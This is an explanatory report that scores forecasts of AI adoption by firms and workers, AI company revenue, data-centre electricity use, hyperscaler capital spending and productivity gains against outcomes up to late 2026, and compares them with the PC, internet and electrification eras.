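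*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' answers about expected and actual AI use for 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the expected rate. According to the bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

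TechInformed, a trade publication, gives some of the underlying numbers. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated growth.

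The table also includes some comparisons from other reports on the same survey. For the first row, Allen's growth figures imply that about 5.7% of firms were using AI in September 2024.

| When firms answered | Period they were predicting | Expected share | Actual share | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Early autumn 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% | 0.9 |
| Start of 2025 | Mid-2025 | about 9% | about 9% | 1.0 |
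| Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | just over 20% | just over 21% | 1.0 |
| By May 2026 | By early November 2026 | 23% at most | 25% | 1.1 |

An average miss of 2 percentage points is small when 20% of firms use AI, but it would have been very large in 2023, when fewer than 4% did. A stricter test is whether firms' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change. In early 2024 they were not. About 5.4% of firms were using AI at the end of February, so a no-change forecast for September was off by 0.3 points, while the firms' own forecast was off by 0.9. The firms' forecast was better in late 2025, when about 18% used AI. It was only about 1 point too low for the second quarter of 2026, while a no-change forecast would have been about 3 points too low.

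The last row of the table suggests that forecasts may already be getting less accurate. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months ranged from 20% to 23%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The share using AI passed 23% in August.

Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge where AI will be useful to them, but they want a longer run of data before concluding this. There are at least two other possible explanations. Growth may have been steadier, which makes forecasting easier. The Census Bureau also changed the question in late 2025, and a firm can probably predict whether someone on its staff will use a chatbot more easily than whether AI will help make its products.

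### Two changes of wording

When the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, measured AI use jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Nobody can tell exactly how much of the jump was real, because the Bureau collected no data between 1 October and 13 November 2025, during the federal government shutdown (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*), and some firms must have started using AI in that time. The new question also means that nobody can properly check the forecasts firms made in summer 2025 for early 2026, so the conclusion that recent forecasts were close depends on only a few comparisons.

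On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks whether a firm used "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called artificial intelligence. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. So far it has made little visible difference to the national figure, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the health care consultancy Kent Applied. The figure was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new wording.

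The figures for single industries are noisier. In health care and social assistance, the share fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had risen by almost 3 points in the previous survey, so the fall may be chance. Small changes in a single survey can mislead even at the national level. The national share dropped by 1.4 points in one survey in February 2026 and then recovered.

### A quarter of firms or two thirds?

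In the latest Census figures, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, 25% of American firms used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Other measures are much higher.

| Who or what is counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks (Census Bureau) | November 2026 | 25% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its employees | around the end of 2025 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
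| US businesses that pay for AI, among customers of Ramp | September 2026 | over 50% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | published February 2026 | 69% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Small firms pull the Census figure down. In Willison's chart of the Census surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four employees. The lowest rate, 21.1%, was among firms with five to nine.

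In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI. The Bureau keeps them in the total, which has the same effect as counting them as non-users. Leaving them out would raise the latest figure from 25% to about 28%, if the same share still don't know.

Surveys also differ in who answers them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever answers the Census Bureau's survey, but they may also feel pressure to say they use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment so far.

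Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, instead measures AI use by what its customers buy. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in Ramp's index were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers include many young technology firms, which probably raises the figure. But the index doesn't count free tools or AI features inside other software, which the Census question could include.

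A forecast that half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2027 has already come true by Ramp's index. By the Census count, the share would have to double in 14 months, after rising by less than half in the past year. The same forecast could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on the measure.

### People: generative AI, the PC and the internet

Workers took up generative AI faster than they took up the PC, and the public took it up faster than the internet. The best-known comparison is by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the survey of workers in the table. They counted from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in late 2022. After three years, about 20% of American adults under 65 were using a PC and about 30% were using the internet. Almost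 55% were using generative AI by August 2025.

The 20% for PCs is higher than the 8% of households that owned a computer in 1984 because many people used one only at work or school.

The newer figures in Allen's review come from the same survey. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, up from 31% a year before, and the latest quarter had the strongest growth in the series. About half of the population used generative AI outside work.

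This comparison depends heavily on the starting date. Hobbyists and small businesses were buying personal computers from 1977, and counting from then, which is also reasonable, the PC took seven years to reach 20%. Developers could use OpenAI's GPT-3, an earlier model of the kind behind ChatGPT, from 2020. Counting from that year, generative AI reached about 55% after five years, while the internet, counting from 1995, reached almost half of Americans in the same time. Few would start from 2020, because the public had hardly heard of GPT-3, but doing so nearly eliminates generative AI's lead over the internet.

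Price explains much of the remaining lead. A PC cost a family hundreds or thousands of dollars, and going online in the 1990s required a PC, a modem and a monthly subscription. Most people could try ChatGPT free on a phone or computer they already had. Generative AI could therefore skip the early stage of the older technologies, when only rich or enthusiastic people would pay for them. But free access also makes adoption less informative, since someone who has paid $2,000 for a computer is likely to use it more than someone who has opened a free account. Less than a third of the American workers who use generative AI at work use it every day, and in another survey that Allen cites, executives most often reported using AI for an hour a week or less.

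Before ChatGPT appeared, hardly anyone published a forecast of how many people would use chatbots, so there are few forecasts to check. In late 2024, OpenAI said it aimed to reach a billion users over the following year. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at that time and about 800 million in October 2025. If weekly users are the right measure, OpenAI had reached about 80% of its target by then.

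### The AI Digest survey

People outside the companies have tried harder to forecast revenue. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. It found the 421 forecasters mainly through the social network X and the site's newsletter. Most had worked in AI or studied it, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the results.

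One question was about the combined annualized revenue (run-rate revenue) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, but they underestimated how much revenue it would generate within a year.

Part of the miss came from the question itself, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion. The OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024, and the real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, and actual revenue would have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times. The old baseline therefore accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the growth estimate for a factor of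 1.4, or about half of the error each in logarithmic terms. Epoch AI's own correction is slightly smaller. It notes that many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the right baseline.

Epoch AI also considered whether forecasters had confused run-rate (annualized) revenue with revenue for the whole year, but thinks this was a minor cause. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year, though the other 22 were too vague to classify. Since the question gave an annualized starting figure, anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have forecast annualized revenue even if they had misread the question.

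The same people did much better on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and worse on public opinion.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems solved | 88% | 80.9% | 0.9 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks solved | 62% | 82% | 1.3 |
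| OSWorld, computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% | 1.2 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 0.3 |

The comparison somewhat favors the benchmark forecasts, because a percentage score can't exceed 100%, while revenue had no such limit. Even so, the rise from 2% to 40% on FrontierMath within a year was large, and the forecasters expected it. This was easier to predict because OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24% soon after the survey opened.

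Among benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because they would suggest that their models were dangerous. Others had not extended the existing trend.

The median forecaster expected public concern about AI to rise but stay low, and it rose even less. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem at the end of 2024, about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology, and that share later rose to 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Most of the few who predicted more than 5% expected job losses to alarm the public.

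The same 421 people made all of the forecasts, so whether the forecasts were too high or too low depended on what was being forecast, not on how optimistic the forecasters were about AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### $110 billion by December 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, came third out of the 421, but she wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question. She had forecast about $17 billion for the end of 2025, and the outcome was 1.8 times that. At first she thought she had predicted the year's total revenue by mistake, since this did come to about $17 billion, but then she realised that she had probably just multiplied the question's baseline by three.

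Cotra then forecast the three companies' annualized revenue for December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of revenue below $60 billion and a 20% chance of revenue above $300 billion. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from.

Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. The two add up to about $131 billion, or 1.2 times Cotra's median, without xAI's much smaller revenue.

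The target date is still a few weeks away. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and it grew by about 7.6% a month from then to the end of October. If it kept growing at that rate until the end of December and OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, the total would be about $144 billion, or 1.3 times the forecast. However, Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

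Newspapers reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but it is $50 billion by OpenAI's own accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained the difference in October. Customers often buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. When a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Both methods are legal. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

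The $131 billion total ($81 billion plus $50 billion) therefore combines two measures. If both companies used Anthropic's method, the total would be about $151 billion, or 1.4 times Cotra's forecast. If both used OpenAI's, it would be lower than $131 billion, but no news report gives figures for both companies by that method. The $131 billion total is probably the fairest for scoring the forecast, because her starting figure for 2025 also came from what each company had reported.

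The two companies' booked revenue is lower. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four quarters at that level would total $108 billion, about a sixth less than the latest run rates imply. Most of the difference comes from growth during and after the quarter.

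Revenue reached the forecast levels a few months early. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion in August 2026. It probably passed Cotra's $110 billion in September, three months before the date she gave. If revenue grew steadily through 2025, the three companies reached the survey's $16 billion in about July, five months early. These timing errors are small for a new technology, and the ratios of actual to forecast revenue are large only because revenue was growing more than fourfold a year.

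### Why revenue beat the forecasts

The forecasts were too low mainly because customers spent more, and much less because there were more customers. Between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose by a factor of about 1.4, while the companies' combined revenue run rate rose by a factor of about 4.3. If all the revenue had come from American firms, spending per firm would have roughly tripled. This is only a rough indication, since much of the revenue comes from consumers and other countries, but the number of adopters grew far too little to explain the rise in revenue.

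You and Bye think that coding agents, programs that write and test software largely by themselves, explain much of the growth in 2026. Businesses often pay for these agents by the amount of computing they use, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a person asking a chatbot a few questions. Coding agents had barely gone on sale when the AI Digest's readers made their forecasts for 2025, so the revenue trend they were extending came mostly from chatbot subscriptions. Forecasters in the late 1990s overestimated internet spending because people were slow to change how they shopped, whereas programmers could start using a coding agent without waiting for anyone else to change.

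OpenAI's recent quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes, and its run rate did not grow in October or November. Outsiders had underestimated the industry's revenue, but OpenAI overestimated its own, partly because customers went to its main rival, Anthropic. The St. Louis Fed notes that the share of businesses paying OpenAI had levelled off after late 2025 and that Anthropic had overtaken it in Ramp's index.

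The revenue question also covered companies that already led the industry when the AI Digest wrote it. Less successful AI products fell far short of their forecasts. Humane, an American start-up, hoped to sell about 100,000 AI Pins in the first year. The pin was a $699 device that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. Humane had received about 10,000 orders when reviewers panned the device in April 2024, and less than a year later it stopped selling the pin and sold most of its assets to HP.

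## Have forecasts of data centre power and AI investment been better?

Forecasts of the electricity used by computing have been badly wrong in both directions. A 1999 forecast was too high by a factor of at least six, and an official projection from 2007 was too high by a factor of about 1.6. The next official projection, in 2016, was too low, partly because it left out AI. Forecasts of AI investment have all been too low. Since 2024, Wall Street analysts have begun every year expecting the large cloud companies to spend much less than they did.

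### Half the grid by 2009

In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber, a columnist, and Mark Mills, a consultant. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in *American Scientist*, quotes their estimate that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kWh a year, about 8% of American electricity. They put the total at 13% after including the electricity used to make and run unconnected computers. Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

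Their figure for 1999 works out at 2,900 kWh per device, or about 330 watts day and night. That is more than a typical PC and screen drew when switched on, though the figure also includes servers and network equipment. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, checked the assumptions against measured data in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999). They cut Mills's estimate of internet electricity use by a factor of about eight.

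Data centres, the buildings that house servers, used about 2% of American electricity in 2010, which gives a forecast ratio of 0.04. This ratio is too low because the forecast also covered PCs and other equipment. But even if that equipment used three times as much electricity as the data centres, the total would be 8% and the ratio 0.16.

Most of the error was in the starting figure. Growth from 8% to 50% is roughly sixfold, and the same growth from the corrected figure of about 1% would have given 6%. RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* notes that Huber and Mills had prepared their analysis for a group funded by a coal association. RMI is not neutral either, since its co-founder, Lovins, was one of their main critics.

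Utilities had some reason to take such claims seriously. During the internet boom, developers proposed many data centres that would each draw 10 megawatts or more, and planners faced a sudden jump in expected demand. Many were never built, according to *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007).

### The projection for 2011

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley Lab, wrote that report for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They estimated that data centres used 61 billion kWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. They projected that use would reach 107 billion kWh in 2011 if current efficiency trends continued, or 125 billion if efficiency improved no faster than in the past.

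Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2016) estimated that electricity use had grown only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, to 70 billion kWh. That implies about 68 billion kWh in 2011, so the forecast ratio is about 0.6 for the lower projection and 0.5 for the higher one.

Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, had already noticed the shortfall in a report he had helped to write. He found that the main cause was fewer servers than expected. In 2007 the market research firm IDC had expected the United States to have 15.4 million servers of the most common type by 2010, but there were about 11.5 million. The financial crisis had cut purchases, and companies had adopted virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several.

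### A flat decade, then AI

The 2016 report extended the new, flatter trend. It projected that data centres would use 73 billion kWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014, although Berkeley Lab (2016) expected the number of servers to grow by 40% between 2010 and 2020. Electricity use per server would therefore have to fall by more than a fifth over that decade.

This was plausible because companies were moving their computing from their own server rooms to very large data centres run by firms such as Amazon and Google. Koomey notes in *Surprise!* that nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to these centres, which kept their servers much busier. Suppose ten servers in an office each work at 10% of capacity and draw 200 watts, and cooling and other overheads double the total to 4,000 watts. Two servers in a large data centre, each working at 50% of capacity and drawing 300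 watts, can do the same work. With overheads of 20%, they need 720 watts. A company can make that saving only once, so after most of the work has moved, further growth in computing adds to electricity use again.

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that use rose to 76 billion kWh in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023. Steady growth between those years would put use in 2020 at 106 billion kWh, but growth was accelerating, so the figure was probably between 76 billion and 106 billion. The forecast ratio is then between 1.0 and 1.5. This understates the error in the growth forecast, because the 2024 report also cut the lab's estimate for 2014 from 70 billion kWh to about 60 billion. Use rose by about a quarter from that lower base by 2018, whereas the 2016 report had expected a rise of 4% by 2020. Actual use from 2018 to 2020 was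 above every scenario in the 2016 report.

Shehabi and colleagues blame the miss on the rise of AI, which the scenarios did not include. From about 2017, companies installed large numbers of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A server with eight of the latest GPUs can draw several kilowatts, compared with a few hundred watts for an ordinary server. But AI was only part of the cause, because the total number of servers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, of which only 4.2 million had AI chips.

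| Forecaster and year | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Computing's share of US electricity, about 2009 | 50% | about 2% for data centres, at most about 8% in all | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| EPA report, 2007, current efficiency trends | Data centre use in 2011, billion kWh | 107 | about 68 | 0.6 |
| EPA report, 2007, historical trends | Data centre use in 2011, billion kWh | 125 | about 68 | 0.5 |
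| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | Data centre use in 2020, billion kWh | 73 | 76 to 106 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

Both official projections extrapolated the growth of the previous few years, and both times the trend soon changed. The figures for actual electricity use are also estimates, because nobody meters all the country's data centres. The lab multiplies the number of servers by the power it assumes each one draws, and revises the results when better data arrive.

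### Projections for 2028 and 2030

In 2024 Shehabi and colleagues projected that data centres would use 325 to 580 billion kWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of American electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same laboratory, provided the first check. Use in 2024 was 192 billion kWh, up 14% and at the low end of the range projected for that year. Four more years of 14% growth would bring it to about 324 billion in 2028, the bottom of the range. Based on the chips that manufacturers expect to ship, Smith and colleagues instead expect 464 billion, which requires growth of about 25% a year.

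For 2030 they project 649 billion kWh, with a range of 521 to 843 billion. The International Energy Agency, using similar methods about a year earlier, projected about 430 billion, below the bottom of that range. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, gives about 390 to 800 billion. The large gap between 430 and 649 billion is the result of growing 14% rather than 22% a year from 2024.

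Smith and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to assumptions about how many chips companies will buy. Market analysts have good information on orders for only six months to two years ahead, so forecasts beyond about 2027 are much less certain. Analysts recently cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their forecasts of chip revenue, because they now expect chips to be more powerful and more expensive.

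How heavily the chips will be used is also uncertain. In 2024 the lab assumed servers answering users' requests ran at 40% of capacity on average. It now assumes they will reach only 20% by 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. If the figure is 30%, and idle servers also draw more power than assumed, electricity use in 2030 would be 782 billion kWh, a fifth higher than the main projection.

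### Analysts and capital spending

Analysts have had a simpler task with investment, because they forecast the capital spending of a few very large cloud companies (hyperscalers) that publish their figures every quarter. Most of this spending goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. Yet Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025 the average analyst forecast implied growth of about 20% for the year. Actual growth was more than 50% both times.

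Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $154 billion in 2023 and $241 billion the year after, then at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the rest of the year, and Goldman Sachs gives a consensus of about $800 billion. The table uses Vanguard's figures for outcomes. The sources may not count the same companies, so the ratios are approximate.

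| When analysts made the forecast | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2024 | $185 billion (20% growth) | $241 billion | 1.3 |
| Start of 2025 | 2025 | $289 billion (20% growth) | $416 billion | 1.4 |
| Start of 2025 | 2026 | about $314 billion | about $777 billion | 2.5 |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $527 billion | about $777 billion | 1.5 |

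The $314 billion figure follows from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an article from the investment firm Coatue, which reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 had risen 65% during 2025, to $518 billion. According to Barton, analysts repeatedly raised their forecasts after companies announced new plans.

Some analysts recognised that forecasts were too low. In August 2025 the consensus was that four of the companies would raise their spending by about $50 billion in 2026, after an expected increase of $115 billion in 2025. Analysts at Roth, an investment bank, called this conservative, according to Morningstar. Goldman Sachs calculated that spending would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the late-1990s telecommunications boom as a share of the economy, and concluded that the consensus of $527 billion could be as much as $200 billion too low. Comparing the boom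 with earlier ones gave a much better estimate than the consensus, though it was still too low. In January 2026 Goldman's analysts also expected spending growth to begin slowing that year (Fortune (2026)), but growth rose from 73% to about 87%.

A forecast of capital spending predicts what a few companies will buy, and these companies can spend a great deal before customers appear. They can build too much, as telecoms companies did with fibre in the late 1990s, so the low forecasts don't show that analysts underestimated demand for AI.

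### Commitments as forecasts

AI developers and cloud companies also sign contracts for computing that they will use years later. Anthropic's November 2026 filing with the US securities regulator includes such commitments. By late October, five cloud companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

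Suppose an AI company has annual revenue of $50 billion, expects $150 billion in three years, and commits to buying $75 billion of computing in that third year. If the forecast is right, computing will cost half its revenue. If revenue only doubles, computing will cost three quarters of it, and if revenue reaches only $75 billion, nothing will be left to pay the staff. If revenue reaches $250 billion, the company will need about $50 billion more computing than it ordered, and will have to buy it at short notice or turn customers away.

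Anthropic seems to have made the second kind of mistake recently. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss and spent about $5 billion on short-term computing. That is a reason to sign larger contracts, just as demand is becoming harder to forecast.

The same forecast can support several companies' plans. When an AI developer commits to buying computing capacity, the cloud company counts the contract as future revenue and orders chips, and the chip maker counts the order as demand. The cloud company's and chip maker's forecasts then both depend on the developer's, so an investor who sees all three companies expecting growth may mistake their expectations for three independent forecasts.

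Goldman Sachs estimates AI-related investment worldwide at $1 trillion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, the average life that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers, and investors want a 10% return, that year's investment has to earn about $264 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together have run-rate revenue of about $131 billion. The comparison is rough because buildings last much longer than chips, and cloud companies also earn money from other AI customers and from using AI in their own products. Still, demand has to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off, and chips bought too early lose value faster than fibre cables do.

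### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip makers lost about a quarter of its value in October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

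The fall shows that investors had become less confident that the spending would pay, or wanted a higher return for taking the risk. It doesn't show that people will use less AI than forecast. In a simple valuation, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the profit growth they expect. If they require 8% and expect 4% growth, the gap is 4 percentage points. Raising the required return to 9.3% would widen the gap to 5.3 points and cut the price by about a quarter. Lowering expected growth to 2.7% would have the same effect, but only this second change involves a lower forecast of profit.

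Even a lower profit forecast doesn't necessarily mean lower use, since competition can push prices down while use grows, as happened with the internet after 2000. Fears of a construction slowdown are about supply. Revenue is more direct evidence of demand, and it was mixed. Anthropic's revenue run rate was still growing in October, while OpenAI's had stopped growing.

The sell-off could still make investment forecasts wrong, because companies that depend on outside money will find it more expensive. Vanguard's figures, compiled before the fall, show spending rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly level until 2030. Analysts had raised their forecasts a long way after three years of being too low, and a cut in spending would now leave them too high.

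## Do economic gains arrive when forecasters expect them?

Economic gains have usually come long after a technology went on sale, and economists have been poor at predicting when. American factories could buy power from central stations for about forty years before electricity did much for their productivity. In the late 1990s official forecasters failed to predict the surge in productivity that computers helped to cause, and ten years later they failed to predict its end. Executives and programmers have expected large gains from AI, but researchers have mostly measured small ones, and in one early experiment they found a loss.

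### Electric motors in factories

In 1990 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his point that Edison's first central power stations were as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were in 1990. Electric lighting and motors did not reach half of their potential users until the 1920s.

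David blamed the delay mostly on slow change in factories. In a typical factory in 1900, one large steam engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

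Redesigning a factory this way was rarely profitable while the old one still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $8 per unit to run, while an electric one costs $6 to run plus $3 per unit for the new building and motors. An owner who has already paid for the steam factory would keep it, because switching would raise the cost from $8 to $9 per unit. Someone building a first factory would choose electricity at $9, because a new steam factory would also cost $3 per unit to build, for a total of $11. The gains therefore arrive as old factories wear out and new ones open.

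Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. The economist John Kendrick, who reconstructed the early figures, estimated that it grew about 0.3% a year in American manufacturing in the 1910s and more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Many new factories opened in the 1920s, and in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Gavin Wright connect the surge to those designed around electric power, but they don't think technology alone explains it.

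David's comparison implied that computers would also raise productivity eventually. He gave no date, so nobody can score the comparison as a forecast, but American productivity growth picked up about five years after he wrote.

### Productivity forecasts in the computer age

The economist Robert Solow made the puzzle famous in 1987, when he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), economists took about 13 more years to agree that information technology was contributing a lot to growth. By then they attributed over a quarter of American growth since the mid-1990s to producing and investing in IT, but they found only limited evidence that computers made the firms using them more productive beyond the normal return on buying equipment.

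Part of the delay before the gains appeared was due to the time it took to improve the statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis did not count software as investment until 1999, and the government also improved its price measures for computers in the late 1990s. A 1997 forecast and the outcome published today therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

But the differences are too large for new definitions to explain. The table compares three forecasts of growth in labour productivity (output per hour) with current federal statistics and gives each forecast's error in percentage points.

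| Forecaster and year | Period | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1997 | 1996 to 2003 | about 1.2% | about 3.2% | 2 points too low |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2004 | The next ten years | 2.6% | about 1.8% | 0.8 points too high |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2006 | 2005 to 2011 | about 2.6% | about 1.8% | 0.8 points too high |

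The Council advises the president, and Dale Jorgenson and his two co-authors were among the leading experts on IT and growth. A miss of 2 points a year over seven years left output per hour about 15% above the forecast. In 1997 the Council forecast productivity growth close to the slow rate of the previous two decades. By 2006 productivity had grown about 3% a year for a decade, and the Council expected only a mild slowdown. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that productivity grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6% a year since.

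The evidence for a computer boom convinced most economists only about five years before the boom ended. Utilities made a similar mistake when they kept assuming 7% growth in electricity use after growth at that rate had ended.

### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a general explanation for delays like these. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also retrain staff, redesign jobs and write new procedures. This work takes money and time, but official statistics mostly don't count what it produces. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are reorganising and rises too fast afterwards, which makes a J-shaped curve on a chart.

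Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. For two years, five of them work on redesigning the business, so output falls to 95. In the third year, all 100 work in the new way and make 110.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per worker, as measured | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Units per worker, counting the redesign as output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The official figures show a 5% fall and then a jump of almost 16%. If statisticians valued the redesign at the five units a day it cost, they would record no fall and then a 10% rise. Part of that 10% is only the return on two years of investment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors made a similar correction for computers and software, and estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official level.

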